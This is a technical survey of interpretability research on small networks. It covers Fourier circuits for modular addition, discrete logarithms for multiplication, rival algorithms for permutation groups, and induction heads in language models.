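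The proof measures the size of a network by summing the cubes of its neurons' norms, whereas ordinary weight decay sums the squares. This choice affects how much of each neuron's input pattern is at its strongest frequency. The share was nearly 100% in networks that matched the theorem's assumptions, and typically about 90% in ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay.

The second property fits some networks better than others. The 512-neuron networks that He and colleagues trained modulo 23 used all 11 frequencies, and the frequencies in Swaroop's networks were spread roughly evenly from 1 to 48. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used only five of the 56 possible frequencies, although its 512 neurons exceed the 448 that the theorem requires for a modulus of 113. It differs from the theorem's networks in several ways, including its attention layer, ReLU neurons and ordinary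 weight decay. The margin argument therefore explains well why a neuron settles on one frequency, but not how many frequencies a transformer uses.

Waves also appear when a network adds more than two numbers. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), a one-layer transformer with 160 attention heads learned to add four numbers modulo 31, and its attention weights formed a two-dimensional cosine pattern.

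### How one frequency wins

Work by He and colleagues connects the margin result to training. At the start of training, the weights are tiny and the softmax gives every answer nearly the same probability. The loss is then close to a constant minus the average gap between the right logit and the mean of all the logits, so reducing the loss increases an average margin. Morwani and colleagues' theorem concerns the margin of the worst pair instead, but the addition table is so regular that both goals lead to the same waves.

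He and colleagues analysed networks that square their inputs and train on the full addition table. Their networks use the same input weights for a and b, so a neuron's output phase should end up at twice its input phase. They call the gap between the output phase and that target the misalignment. A wave grows at a rate proportional to the cosine of its misalignment. A wave that starts 60 degrees out therefore grows half as fast as a perfectly aligned one of the same strength, and a wave more than 90 degrees out shrinks at first. As a wave gets stronger, its misalignment also falls faster, which speeds up its growth further.

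He and colleagues proved that if all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same strength, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate. When the strengths differ, a higher starting strength also helps a frequency dominate. They compare this to a lottery in which the random starting weights are the tickets. This dependence on the starting weights would explain why Nanda and colleagues found different frequencies in each training run.

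Each frequency has the same chance of being learned only because the inputs are arbitrary symbols, which give all frequencies the same strength. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) studied inputs that give frequencies different strengths. They represented each number *a* by a fixed list of *p* values, shifted by *a* places, and trained a network to output the list for *a* + *b*. In one experiment with *p* = 20, the list was a sum of three waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. The network learned frequency 1 first, then 3, then 5. The loss fell in steps, with a long plateau before each drop.

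According to their analysis, which again assumes squaring neurons and the full table, the shortest possible wait before the network learns the next frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of that frequency's strength. Halving the strength makes this minimum eight times as long, if nothing else changes. So how the data represent the numbers can determine which features a network learns first, even when the rule and the set of pairs stay the same.

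### A symmetric task and a symmetric sample

The derivations above all use a symmetry of addition: increasing a by k and decreasing b by k leaves the sum unchanged. In *Harmonics of Learning*, Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) proved a more general connection between symmetry and waves. If certain kinds of network give the same output whichever transformation from a finite group is applied to the input, then under some further conditions their weights recover that group's Fourier transform. For cyclic shifts, the transform is made up of ordinary waves.

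The proof doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. But it assumes the network already has the symmetry, which a network trained on a sample first has to acquire. The theorem also covers deep networks only in part, so it can't be applied directly to the addition transformers.

Symmetry in the training sample can have the opposite effect and prevent a learner from generalising. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) showed this for kernel machines, which predict by measuring how similar a new input is to each training input. The paper's version repeatedly fits a predictor to the training examples, measures which changes to the input affect the predictor's output most, and uses the result to redefine similarity. It has no neurons and doesn't learn by gradient descent, but when trained on a random half of the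 pairs modulo 61, it got all the others right.

The researchers then trained the machine on every pair except the 61 of the form (a, a). It saw 3,660 of the 3,721 pairs, about 98% of the table, but got none of the missing sums right. Next, they moved one random pair from the training set to the test set. With a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that falls off smoothly with distance, test accuracy rose from 0% to 98%.

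The reason seems to be that the original training set contained the mirror image (b, a) of every pair (a, b) in it. The machine learned this symmetry and no others, so it could work out the answer to a new pair only if that pair's mirror image was in the training set. This could never help with a new pair (a, a), which is its own mirror image. Removing a single pair left its mirror image in the set without a partner, but removing pairs together with their mirror images never helped, however many the researchers took out.

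Withholding a single pair also makes the machine fail, for a related reason. Every pair maps to itself under some combination of a swap and a shift. For (3, 5), swapping gives (5, 3), and moving 2 from the first number to the second gives (3, 5) again. If two pairs are missing, the machine succeeds only when b − a differs between them.

Tomàs and colleagues tested this explanation by giving a machine the swap symmetry at the start and training it on a random half of the table modulo 29. It got an unseen pair right exactly when the pair's mirror image was in the training set. When they trained on the same symmetric set but started the machine with a different symmetry, it got all the (a, a) sums right, so a symmetric sample doesn't make failure on those sums inevitable.

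The size of the effect depends on the kernel. With a quadratic kernel, which squares a weighted product of the two inputs, accuracy reached 62% after Tomàs and colleagues moved 100 random pairs and 91% after they moved 200. They caution that other models may behave differently on the same data, and they did not run these tests on neural networks.

The networks of He and colleagues went through a similar stage. When trained on 75% of the pairs, they first got only the training pairs and their mirror images right, but later generalised. The parallel is imperfect because these networks treat (a, b) and (b, a) as the same input by design.

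In modular addition, symmetry can turn any pair of numbers into any other pair with the same answer. Tomàs and colleagues point out that most datasets don't have this property. With handwritten digits, for instance, there may be no useful set of transformations that turns one 7 into all the others.

### What survives when some answers are wrong

Training examples can also contain errors. Swaroop's rebuilt networks, which keep only each neuron's main frequency and phases, show how much of the algorithm remains at different rates of random error. The table gives accuracy on unseen pairs, averaged over 15 runs. The last column uses the weights from when the network first got 99% of its training examples right. At that point, the network's own accuracy on unseen pairs was 0.1% or less.

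| Wrong training answers | Trained network | Rebuilt from final weights | Rebuilt from early weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 85.2% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 98.5% | 78.0% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 95.8% | 67.6% |

Applying the same procedure to random weights gave about 1% accuracy, which is chance level, so the procedure doesn't create the algorithm by itself. But it does clean up the learned waves by giving them all the same strength and dropping their offsets. When Swaroop kept the learned strengths and offsets, the early weights gave only 37% to 63%. The procedure also assumes the usual relation between input and output phases. In tanh networks the output phase can be off by half a turn, and in those cases the rebuilt networks scored about 1%, although the originals were nearly perfect.

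Wang and colleagues' error estimate helps explain why so much of the algorithm survives. Random wrong answers weaken the useful term, by 30% in the worst case here, but they cancel out, so they don't strengthen any competing pattern. Systematic errors would not cancel out like this.

With more data, a network can overcome some of the noise by itself. Wang and colleagues trained networks on 80% of the pairs modulo 113, with 10% of the answers wrong. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the answers, even the wrong ones, and failed on unseen pairs. With a suitable amount of weight decay, it did not memorise the errors and got nearly all the unseen pairs right. With twice that amount, it failed to learn.

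Early in training, the loss on the wrong answers falls faster than the loss on the right ones. The wrong answers are random, so some pairs with the same first number share an answer, and a network can improve on several examples at once by linking that number directly to the answer. It can't do this with correct addition, because pairs with the same first number all have different answers.

### If some pairs were more common than others

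A brief search found no experiment on sums of two numbers that deliberately varies how often each pair occurs. The closest evidence comes from the networks that He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs. These networks can't distinguish (a, b) from (b, a), so a pair effectively counts twice if its mirror image is also in the training set. The networks memorised those pairs first, and their accuracy on the pairs that counted once fell to zero before they learned these too. The double counting changed the order of learning, but the networks still ended up with waves.

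The two theoretical accounts lead to different predictions for stronger imbalances. If small numbers were much more common than large ones, the matrices in the derivation from the training data would no longer be pure shifts and in general would not commute, so they would not share a set of waves as eigenvectors. The linear terms would also return, because knowing *a* alone would help predict the answer. Early training would then favour something other than clean waves.

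The margin, by contrast, depends only on the worst pair, so how often a pair occurs doesn't matter as long as it occurs at all. With an extremely weak penalty on the weights, the best solution for a squaring network would still consist of waves. At ordinary strengths of weight decay, however, a network might do better to leave the rarest pairs wrong than to enlarge its weights to get them right.

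## Multiplication and permutations: when the right description was not known in advance

Sine and cosine waves describe modular addition well, and a standard Fourier transform finds them. The right description was less obvious for closely related operations. Researchers who studied very similar networks sometimes found no readable algorithm, or found two different ones.

### Multiplication as addition of exponents

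Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. For addition, the embedding table again had strong waves at only a few frequencies. For multiplication, the table had all the frequencies at about equal strength, mostly as cosines. The networks got unseen products right, but Furuta and colleagues did not try to write a formula for how the networks computed them.

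In one experiment, they froze parts of a network that had learned addition and trained the rest on multiplication. Freezing the embedding table hindered learning, but freezing everything between the embedding and output tables sped it up, as it also did when going from multiplication to addition. The middle of an addition network adds angles, whichever numbers those angles stand for. Multiplication might therefore use the same middle, with the numbers placed around the circles in a different order.

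Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found such an order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The exponent is called the number's discrete logarithm.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Cosine of (logarithm/6) of a turn | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

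Multiplication modulo 7 becomes addition modulo 6 when each number is relabelled by its base-3 logarithm, except for 0, which is not a power of 3. For example, the logarithms of 4 and 5 are 4 and 5. Their sum is 9, which is equivalent to 3 because the powers of 3 repeat every six steps. The number with logarithm 3 is 6, which is also the remainder when 4 × 5 = 20 is divided by 7.

The last row of the table is a smooth wave when read in order of the logarithm: 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5. An ordinary Fourier transform takes the values in order of the numbers, and in that order they jump up and down. By a classical result in number theory on the size of Gauss sums, a matching cosine and sine of the logarithm have exactly the same combined strength at every nonzero frequency when rewritten as ordinary waves. A network with only a few waves of the logarithm would therefore produce the flat spectrum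 that Furuta and colleagues saw.

Nguyen trained a transformer on products modulo 113, with the same architecture and settings that Nanda and colleagues had used for addition, and analysed it both ways:

| Measure | Ordinary waves | Waves of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Key frequencies in the embedding table | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
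| Average share of a neuron's energy at its strongest frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

The proposed score for a candidate c is a weighted sum of cos(2πk(log a + log b − log c)/112) over the frequencies k = 2, 8, 47 and 56. The cosine at frequency 56 is 1 for even logarithms and −1 for odd ones, so it depends only on whether a number is a perfect square modulo 113. The logarithms of the right answer ab and the wrong answer −ab differ by 56, so the even frequencies 2, 8 and 56 give both answers the same score, and only frequency 47 distinguishes them.

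Nguyen found similarly sparse spectra for ten primes between 59 and 113, and in about 80% of training runs modulo 113. This evidence shows which patterns the weights and neurons contain, but Nguyen reports no ablations and no test that substitutes the formula for the logits. The case is therefore weaker than the one for addition, and the account of the middle layers relies on the analogy with addition.

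The discrete logarithm was hardly an unknown idea. Nguyen notes that earlier researchers had already found it in weights they derived by hand for a simpler network. What was missing was the step of applying it to the trained transformer. (The Othello network posed a similar problem, and its board became easy to read once researchers described each disc relative to the player to move.)

Other operations may have no such description, or perhaps nobody has tried the right one. Furuta and colleagues found sparse waves in networks that learned (a + b)². For a² + ab + b², networks trained from scratch generalised only when trained on 80% of the table, and no sparse pattern appeared in the embedding. They call this expression non-factorisable, which is true over the integers, but modulo 97 it equals (a + 36b)(a + 62b), so a readable solution may still exist.

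### Permutations: matrices or cosets

A permutation is a rearrangement of objects. Three objects have six permutations, which form the group S3. Applying permutation b and then permutation a gives another permutation, written ab. Unlike in addition, the order can matter. The 120 permutations of five objects form the group S5. Two teams studied networks with one hidden layer that learned to combine permutations in S5, and read different algorithms out of them.

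*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the networks multiply matrices. If the three objects that S3 permutes are placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation is a rotation by 0, 120 or 240 degrees, or a reflection, and has a 2-by-2 matrix. The matrix for ab is the product of the matrices for a and b. A set of matrices with this property is called a representation of the group.

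To score a candidate c, the network would multiply the matrix for ab by the matrix that undoes c, then add up the diagonal entries of the product to get its trace. If c is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has trace 2. Otherwise the product is either a reflection, with trace 0, or a rotation by 120 or 240 degrees, with trace −1. For modular addition, the matrices are all rotations and the trace becomes 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the original Fourier algorithm is a special case.

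Chughtai and colleagues found two representations in their main S5 network. One assigns each permutation a 4-by-4 matrix, and the other assigns it 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the neurons' output with the exact matrix entries for ab reduced the loss by 70%.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up but concluded instead that the networks sort permutations into classes. Of the six permutations in S3, two leave the object in place 1 where it is, two move it to place 2 and two move it to place 3. The pair that leaves it where it is forms a subgroup, because combining its members always gives a member of the pair. The three pairs are the cosets of that subgroup. Sorting the permutations by where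 the object that ends up in place 3 came from gives a different set of three pairs.

Suppose a neuron has to test whether ab moves an object from place 1 to place 3. Permutation b moves the object from place 1 to some place m, and permutation a moves the object in some place n to place 3, so ab passes the test exactly when m = n. The neuron can add 1, 0 or −1 depending on m and subtract 1, 0 or −1 depending on n, which gives zero when m = n. ReLU lets positive differences through, and a second neuron with the signs reversed detects the negative ones. Whenever either neuron fires, the network favours the candidates that don't move an object from place 1 to place 3. Nine such tests identify any permutation in S3, and 25 do so in S5.

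The logits can't settle which reading is right. In the coset reading, a candidate's score depends on how many objects it sends to the same place as ab:

| What remains after undoing c | Trace | Objects sent to the same place |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (c is right) | 2 | 3 |
| A reflection | 0 | 1 |
| A rotation by 120 or 240 degrees | −1 | 0 |

The two columns always differ by 1, and adding a constant to every logit does not change the softmax output, so on S3 the two algorithms would give identical probabilities. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this link, so the match between logits and traces is not evidence against the coset algorithm.

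Telling matrix multiplication apart from a method based on cosets requires evidence from inside the network. A typical mixture of matrix entries takes a different value for each of the six permutations of three objects, while a coset neuron's input from one permutation takes only three values. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on the permutations of five objects (S5) and 100 on the permutations of six. By their measure, more than 99.2% of the neurons concentrated on the cosets of some subgroup, most of them almost perfectly. Deleting the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the representation that uses 1 and −1.

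They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron detect both kinds of mismatch. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, as the coset account predicts. But in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran the same interventions on a network that the coset account cannot fit, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions are therefore weak evidence for the coset account.

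Wu and colleagues argue that both teams had described real properties of the neurons. In S3, for example, a neuron's weights might record how far along a fixed direction one corner of the triangle lands. This value is a mixture of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues said. It also depends only on where that corner goes, so it is constant on cosets. Both accounts lacked a precise description of how the neurons combine.

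S5 has two representations with 4-by-4 matrices (apart from changes of coordinates), and the fuller account also explains why networks learn one of them much more often. According to Wu and colleagues, the smallest complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the common one and 100 for the other.

They then tested the explanations by using them to prove lower bounds on accuracy, the method that Gross and colleagues had used on the network that picks the largest of four numbers. They trained 100 networks on S5. A proof based on cosets gave a lower bound of 0% for every network. A proof based on the combined account gave an average lower bound of 50.4%, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input. This bound was nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. They inspected the networks and found that 45 of the 100 departed from the proposed structure, for example by leaving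 out some of the required neurons.

The 0% guarantee shows how much the coset reading left unspecified. It doesn't refute that reading, because Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn an informal account into a proof and may have been too pessimistic. Even the better account covers only about half of the networks, all trained on a group that mathematicians understand completely.

### Clock and Pizza

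Researchers disagree about addition itself, too. *The Clock and the Pizza* examines transformers that add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed at equal weights. The Clock is the original Fourier algorithm, and the Pizza is the method that works from the midpoint between a and b. The Pizza's score for a candidate c is the Clock's score multiplied by an extra factor:

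Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, but their sums are 8 and 10, so a Pizza with one circle can't distinguish the two sums. Several circles with different frequencies make up for this. In one network with fixed attention, a single circle got 32.8% of the sums right and three circles got 91.4%.

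For each of those three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. In the comparison network with ordinary attention, the right answer's score depended much less on the distance between a and b. The researchers then trained networks with different mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the learned algorithm changed from the Pizza to the Clock at a fairly sharp boundary, though some networks seemed to combine the two.

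Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others placed them along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the paper leaves those for later work. A reader who saw only the circular networks would overestimate how reliably training produces a readable algorithm.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* fits the Clock and the Pizza into one template, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13. A neuron whose frequency shares a factor with the modulus can supply one such condition exactly, because it responds equally to all the numbers in a coset. This is impossible with a prime modulus, but a neuron still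 fires on numbers that lie close together on its circle, which form an "approximate coset". Combining the conditions from different frequencies leaves only one possible answer.

The same work proves that a few frequencies are enough. For modulus 113, its formula implies that four random frequencies give the right answer at least an even chance of beating every other candidate by a tenth of its own score. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the counts in trained networks followed that pattern. This helps explain why transformers use so few frequencies, a question the margin theorem left open. Networks with one hidden layer and no embedding table tend to use all of them, but adding either a trainable embedding table or more layers reduces the number to a handful, for reasons nobody knows.

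This template is general enough to fit networks that combine their waves in different ways, so it doesn't settle the disagreement about mechanism. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) test the mechanism directly in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. The neurons' inputs should trace out a circle if the network has computed the sum of the angles before the MLP layer, and fill a disc if it has only added the two points. Across hundreds of networks trained modulo 59, the inputs usually formed a disc, whether attention was fixed or learned. They also formed a disc in a trained Clock network that the earlier researchers had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

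The finding is strong evidence that the two architectures differ less than they seemed to. The conclusion that the Clock never arises is harder to accept in full, because Nanda and colleagues found two attention heads that multiply waves before the neurons receive them, although mainly for two of the five frequencies. Both sides agree on the circles, the frequencies and the final cosine scores, but disagree about how much of the multiplication happens in attention.

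### When several explanations pass the same test

Further work on the disputes over permutations and addition brought rival interpretations closer together, but such convergence is not guaranteed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where incompatible explanations all pass the usual tests perfectly. They used networks small enough to list every candidate explanation.

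Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained on XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The two procedures always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps.

Méloux and Portet's team first searched for subsets of the network that reproduce XOR on their own. They found many, and each allowed several consistent assignments of logic gates to its neurons. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behave like the algorithms' intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, each in more than one place.

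XOR has only four possible inputs, which leave few chances to tell explanations apart, so we can't infer from this example how many rival explanations a larger task would have. Still, it shows that more than one circuit can replace the whole network without any loss of accuracy. The third test for a clean extraction, replacing the network's parts with the description, therefore can't by itself establish that an explanation is unique. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could drop the demand for uniqueness and ask only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. Either account of XOR would do for those purposes. Which one is right would matter more to someone who wanted to know how the network will respond to damage or further training.

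### Are toy tasks chosen because they are easy?

In his 2023 series *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, Stephen Casper objects that toy tasks are unusually easy to decode and that researchers pick them for that reason. On this view, success with modular addition is weak evidence about networks trained on tasks that weren't chosen for their neat mathematics.

The work on groups supports part of the objection. Stander and colleagues list the advantages they had: every possible input, a small network, and a deterministic task with a well-developed mathematical theory. They still found the project difficult, and the circuits surprised them. Multiplication is a partial counterexample, because the standard analysis failed on it until the discrete logarithm made the solution readable. But the researchers again knew the correct answer to every input, and the mathematics they needed was already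 in textbooks. None of these cases tests whether people can recover an algorithm when they don't know what the network is supposed to compute.

Nanda argues that toy models are worth studying because the circuits found in them recur in larger ones. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda call the general idea universality, and write that if it is false, the field should put more effort into automated methods that work directly on large networks. Their own results were mixed. Every network they examined appeared to use representations, but which ones it learned, and how many, varied between training runs on the same group. They still hope for a "periodic table" of features that recur across real tasks. The best-known example of a recurring circuit is the induction head, which researchers first described in two-layer, attention-only transformers and later found in much larger language models.

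## Induction heads: a copying rule found in models trained on text

An induction head makes a model more likely to predict token B after token A if B followed A earlier in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains how a small language model does this, based on an analysis of its weights. The model was trained on ordinary text, which makes this the only one of the three well-known cases in which a readable circuit formed on natural data.

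Models trained on text are harder to check than the addition networks, for two reasons. Researchers can't test every input, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples. Text also has no correct next token, only more and less likely ones. Elhage and colleagues instead computed tables from the weights, with one row and one column for every token. They also made up test strings whose continuation they knew in advance. For everything else, researchers have had to rely on the average loss over samples of real text.

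### Two heads and a made-up name

Suppose that a tokenizer splits the made-up name Brovik into "Bro" and "vik", and that a text reads "Brovik slept. Bro". The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers, a previous-token head and an induction head:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Bro | vik | slept | . | Bro |
| Copied from one position back | – | Bro | vik | slept | . |

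1. At every position, the previous-token head attends to the position just before and copies that token into the residual stream. This produces the bottom row of the table.
2. At position 5, the induction head compares the current token, "Bro", with the bottom row. It finds a match at position 2 and puts most of its attention there.
3. The head then copies the token that stands at position 2, which is "vik", and raises its logit.

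The head uses the bottom row to match and the row above it to copy, so it attends to the token after the earlier "Bro" rather than to "Bro" itself. If nothing matches, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing to the output.

A standard one-layer model can't do this. Its attention scores depend on the current token, the earlier token and their positions, and the "vik" at position 2 contains no information about the "Bro" before it. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models also copy a lot (10 of the 12 heads in one model did), but only to places where the copied token could plausibly follow the token before it. The model has to learn the plausible pairs during training, so this kind of copying is little help with a new name.

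Attention heads in one-layer models also make a characteristic mistake, because where a head attends is separate from what it copies. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

### Reading two tables from the weights

Elhage and colleagues made the problem tractable by training transformers without MLP layers. If we hold the attention patterns fixed and ignore the rescaling steps, the logits of such a model are a sum over paths from input tokens to outputs. Each path is a product of weight matrices that starts with the embedding table and ends with the output table, so the product's rows and columns correspond to tokens. The arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream cancel out in the product.

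Two of these products describe an ideal induction head:

- attention score from position i to position j = M[token at i, token at j−1]
- amount added to the logit of candidate c = (attention paid to j) × C[c, token at j]

The matching table M involves the token at j−1 because it passes through the previous-token head. The copying table C describes what the induction head does with a token it attends to. If the head follows the copying rule, both tables should have large values on the diagonal, where each token is paired with itself, and small values elsewhere.

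Each table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect, so Elhage and colleagues summarised them by their eigenvalues. An eigenvector of C is a mixture of tokens that C turns into a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, the tokens in the mixture raise their own logits, which is a form of copying. A random table of this kind has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. For all the induction heads in the two-layer model they examined, the eigenvalues of both tables were overwhelmingly positive.

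Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads by how strongly they read from a first-layer head, which risks circularity. But a strong connection can also have negative eigenvalues, so the sign was a real test. The test isn't conclusive, because positive eigenvalues show only that a table copies on average, and some tokens may be exceptions. For example, the 2-by-2 table with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet its first token lowers its own logit.

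Two of the induction heads rely on a second head, which attends to the last several tokens. The original diagram showed the induction heads reading from only one first-layer head, but Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind it and corrected the diagram.

### Why a rule for 50,000 tokens can be short

A table for every path isn't enough to make the algorithm readable. Elhage and colleagues compare an expanded one-layer model to a large database that is no longer mysterious but that nobody can hold in their head. The copying rule is much shorter because it treats all tokens alike.

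If every "Bro" in the example becomes "Zan" and every "vik" becomes "tol", the rule predicts "tol". Any consistent renaming of the vocabulary changes the prediction in the same way. A table that stays the same under every renaming can contain only two different values, one on the diagonal and one off it, because a renaming can move any diagonal entry to any other diagonal position, and any off-diagonal entry to any other off-diagonal position. Only the difference between the two values affects the softmax, so a single number is enough to describe the effect of each table of 2.5 billion entries. In modular addition, the corresponding symmetry was under shifts, and it led to Fourier features instead of diagonals.

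A real head can only approximate this. Heads typically pass on 64 or 128 dimensions, so the directions for 50,000 tokens have to overlap, and the head will confuse some tokens with others. Repeated tokens also differ in how well they predict what comes next. A repeated "the" is a much weaker clue than a repeated "Bro".

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a task whose data do have the symmetry. They gave a two-layer network a list of items, each followed by a label, and then repeated one item, whose label the network had to output. For an ordinary attention-only transformer with 32 tokens and 32 positions, they could display all the expanded tables at once. One diagonal dominated each layer. The first layer attended to the previous position, the second attended to the position whose copied item matched the repeated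 one, and the output layer produced the token that the second layer had retrieved.

They then proved that training can move the weights of a simplified version of the network in only 19 directions, whatever the length D of the vectors that represent items and labels. In this version, the layers place their outputs side by side instead of adding them together, and there are 28D² weights, or 114,688 for D = 64. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every training step uses the whole data distribution, and that rotating all the items, all the labels or all the position vectors leaves the distribution unchanged.

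The argument resembles the one about renaming. Rotating the data doesn't change the distribution, so it can't change the average gradient. The only blocks of weights that meet this requirement are multiples of the identity matrix or of one fixed matrix that links an item's position to its label's position. Weights of zero already have this form, so each step preserves it.

Only three of the 19 numbers grew large. One makes each label attend to its item, one makes the repeated item attend to the right label, and one sends that label to the output. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three numbers, the induction head emerged slightly sooner. They also proved that, in this case, the time it takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length.

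This extraction is about as clean as possible, though the data were synthetic and perfectly symmetric. The result explains why a diagonal is the natural solution for a copying task, but it doesn't show how close a model trained on text comes to a diagonal.

### Random tokens as a test

In real text, it is hard to tell copying from knowledge of the language. A model that completes a second "Harry" with "Potter" may be copying, or it may have learned the pair by seeing it thousands of times in training. Elhage and colleagues removed the ambiguity by drawing tokens at random and repeating the whole sequence three times. The statistics of ordinary text don't help predict such a sequence, and the model had seen nothing like it in training. The induction heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

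The test also supplies the ground truth that text lacks, because researchers know where an induction head should attend and what it should copy. It became the standard definition of an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. The prefix-matching score measures the first behavior as the average share of attention that the head gives to the expected position, taken over the second copy of the sequence. With 50 random tokens repeated once, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.01, while clear induction heads score 0.75 or more.

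A high score shows that a head can follow the copying rule, but not what else the head does on ordinary text. The definition also no longer refers to the mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produces the same output through a different mechanism. An earlier head seems to find the previous copy of the current token and pass on its position, and the induction head moves that position forward by one.

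### The case for induction heads in large models

Olsson and colleagues asked how much of a language model's ability to learn from its context comes from induction heads. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. They studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The training data were mostly web pages and books, with about 10% Python code in the main mixture. No model saw the same text twice, so memorising passages would have helped little in training.

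In every model with more than one layer, the measure jumped early in training from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 in loss means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability, as a geometric average. Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models did not form induction heads, and their measure did not jump.

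The changes in individual predictions also fitted the copying rule, even where the rule gives the wrong word. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" after earlier examples. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The addition networks made too few errors to allow a comparable test.

To go beyond a coincidence in timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at every position, the vector against which attention scores are computed, with the key from the position before:

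new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j−1), where s is a learned number between 0 and 1.

This performs the same function as the previous-token head, so one layer should be enough. One-layer models with the change did show the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before.

The most direct evidence comes from removing heads. In small attention-only models, almost all of the improvement between the 50th and 500th token depended on induction heads. Small models with MLP layers gave similar results, but these are harder to interpret, because attention and MLP layers may produce the improvement together and removing a head disturbs both. Olsson and colleagues had no such ablations for their full-scale models. They graded their own evidence as follows:

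| Claim about learning from context | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For the large models they relied partly on examples. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that pass the random-token test but also do something more abstract:

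| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats text word for word | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translates between English, French and German | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Matches patterns | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Olsson and colleagues tested the pattern-matching head on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the same type. They suggest that such heads follow the copying rule with looser matching: if B followed A earlier in the text, the head predicts something similar to B after something similar to A. The proposal is plausible, but they could not reverse-engineer these heads, and the evidence comes from a handful of tasks.

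The argument from timing is also inconclusive. The jump might mark the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at once. A large model has more heads that could form those other circuits. Each large model also has only about 15 saved snapshots, so two events can seem closer together in time than they were.

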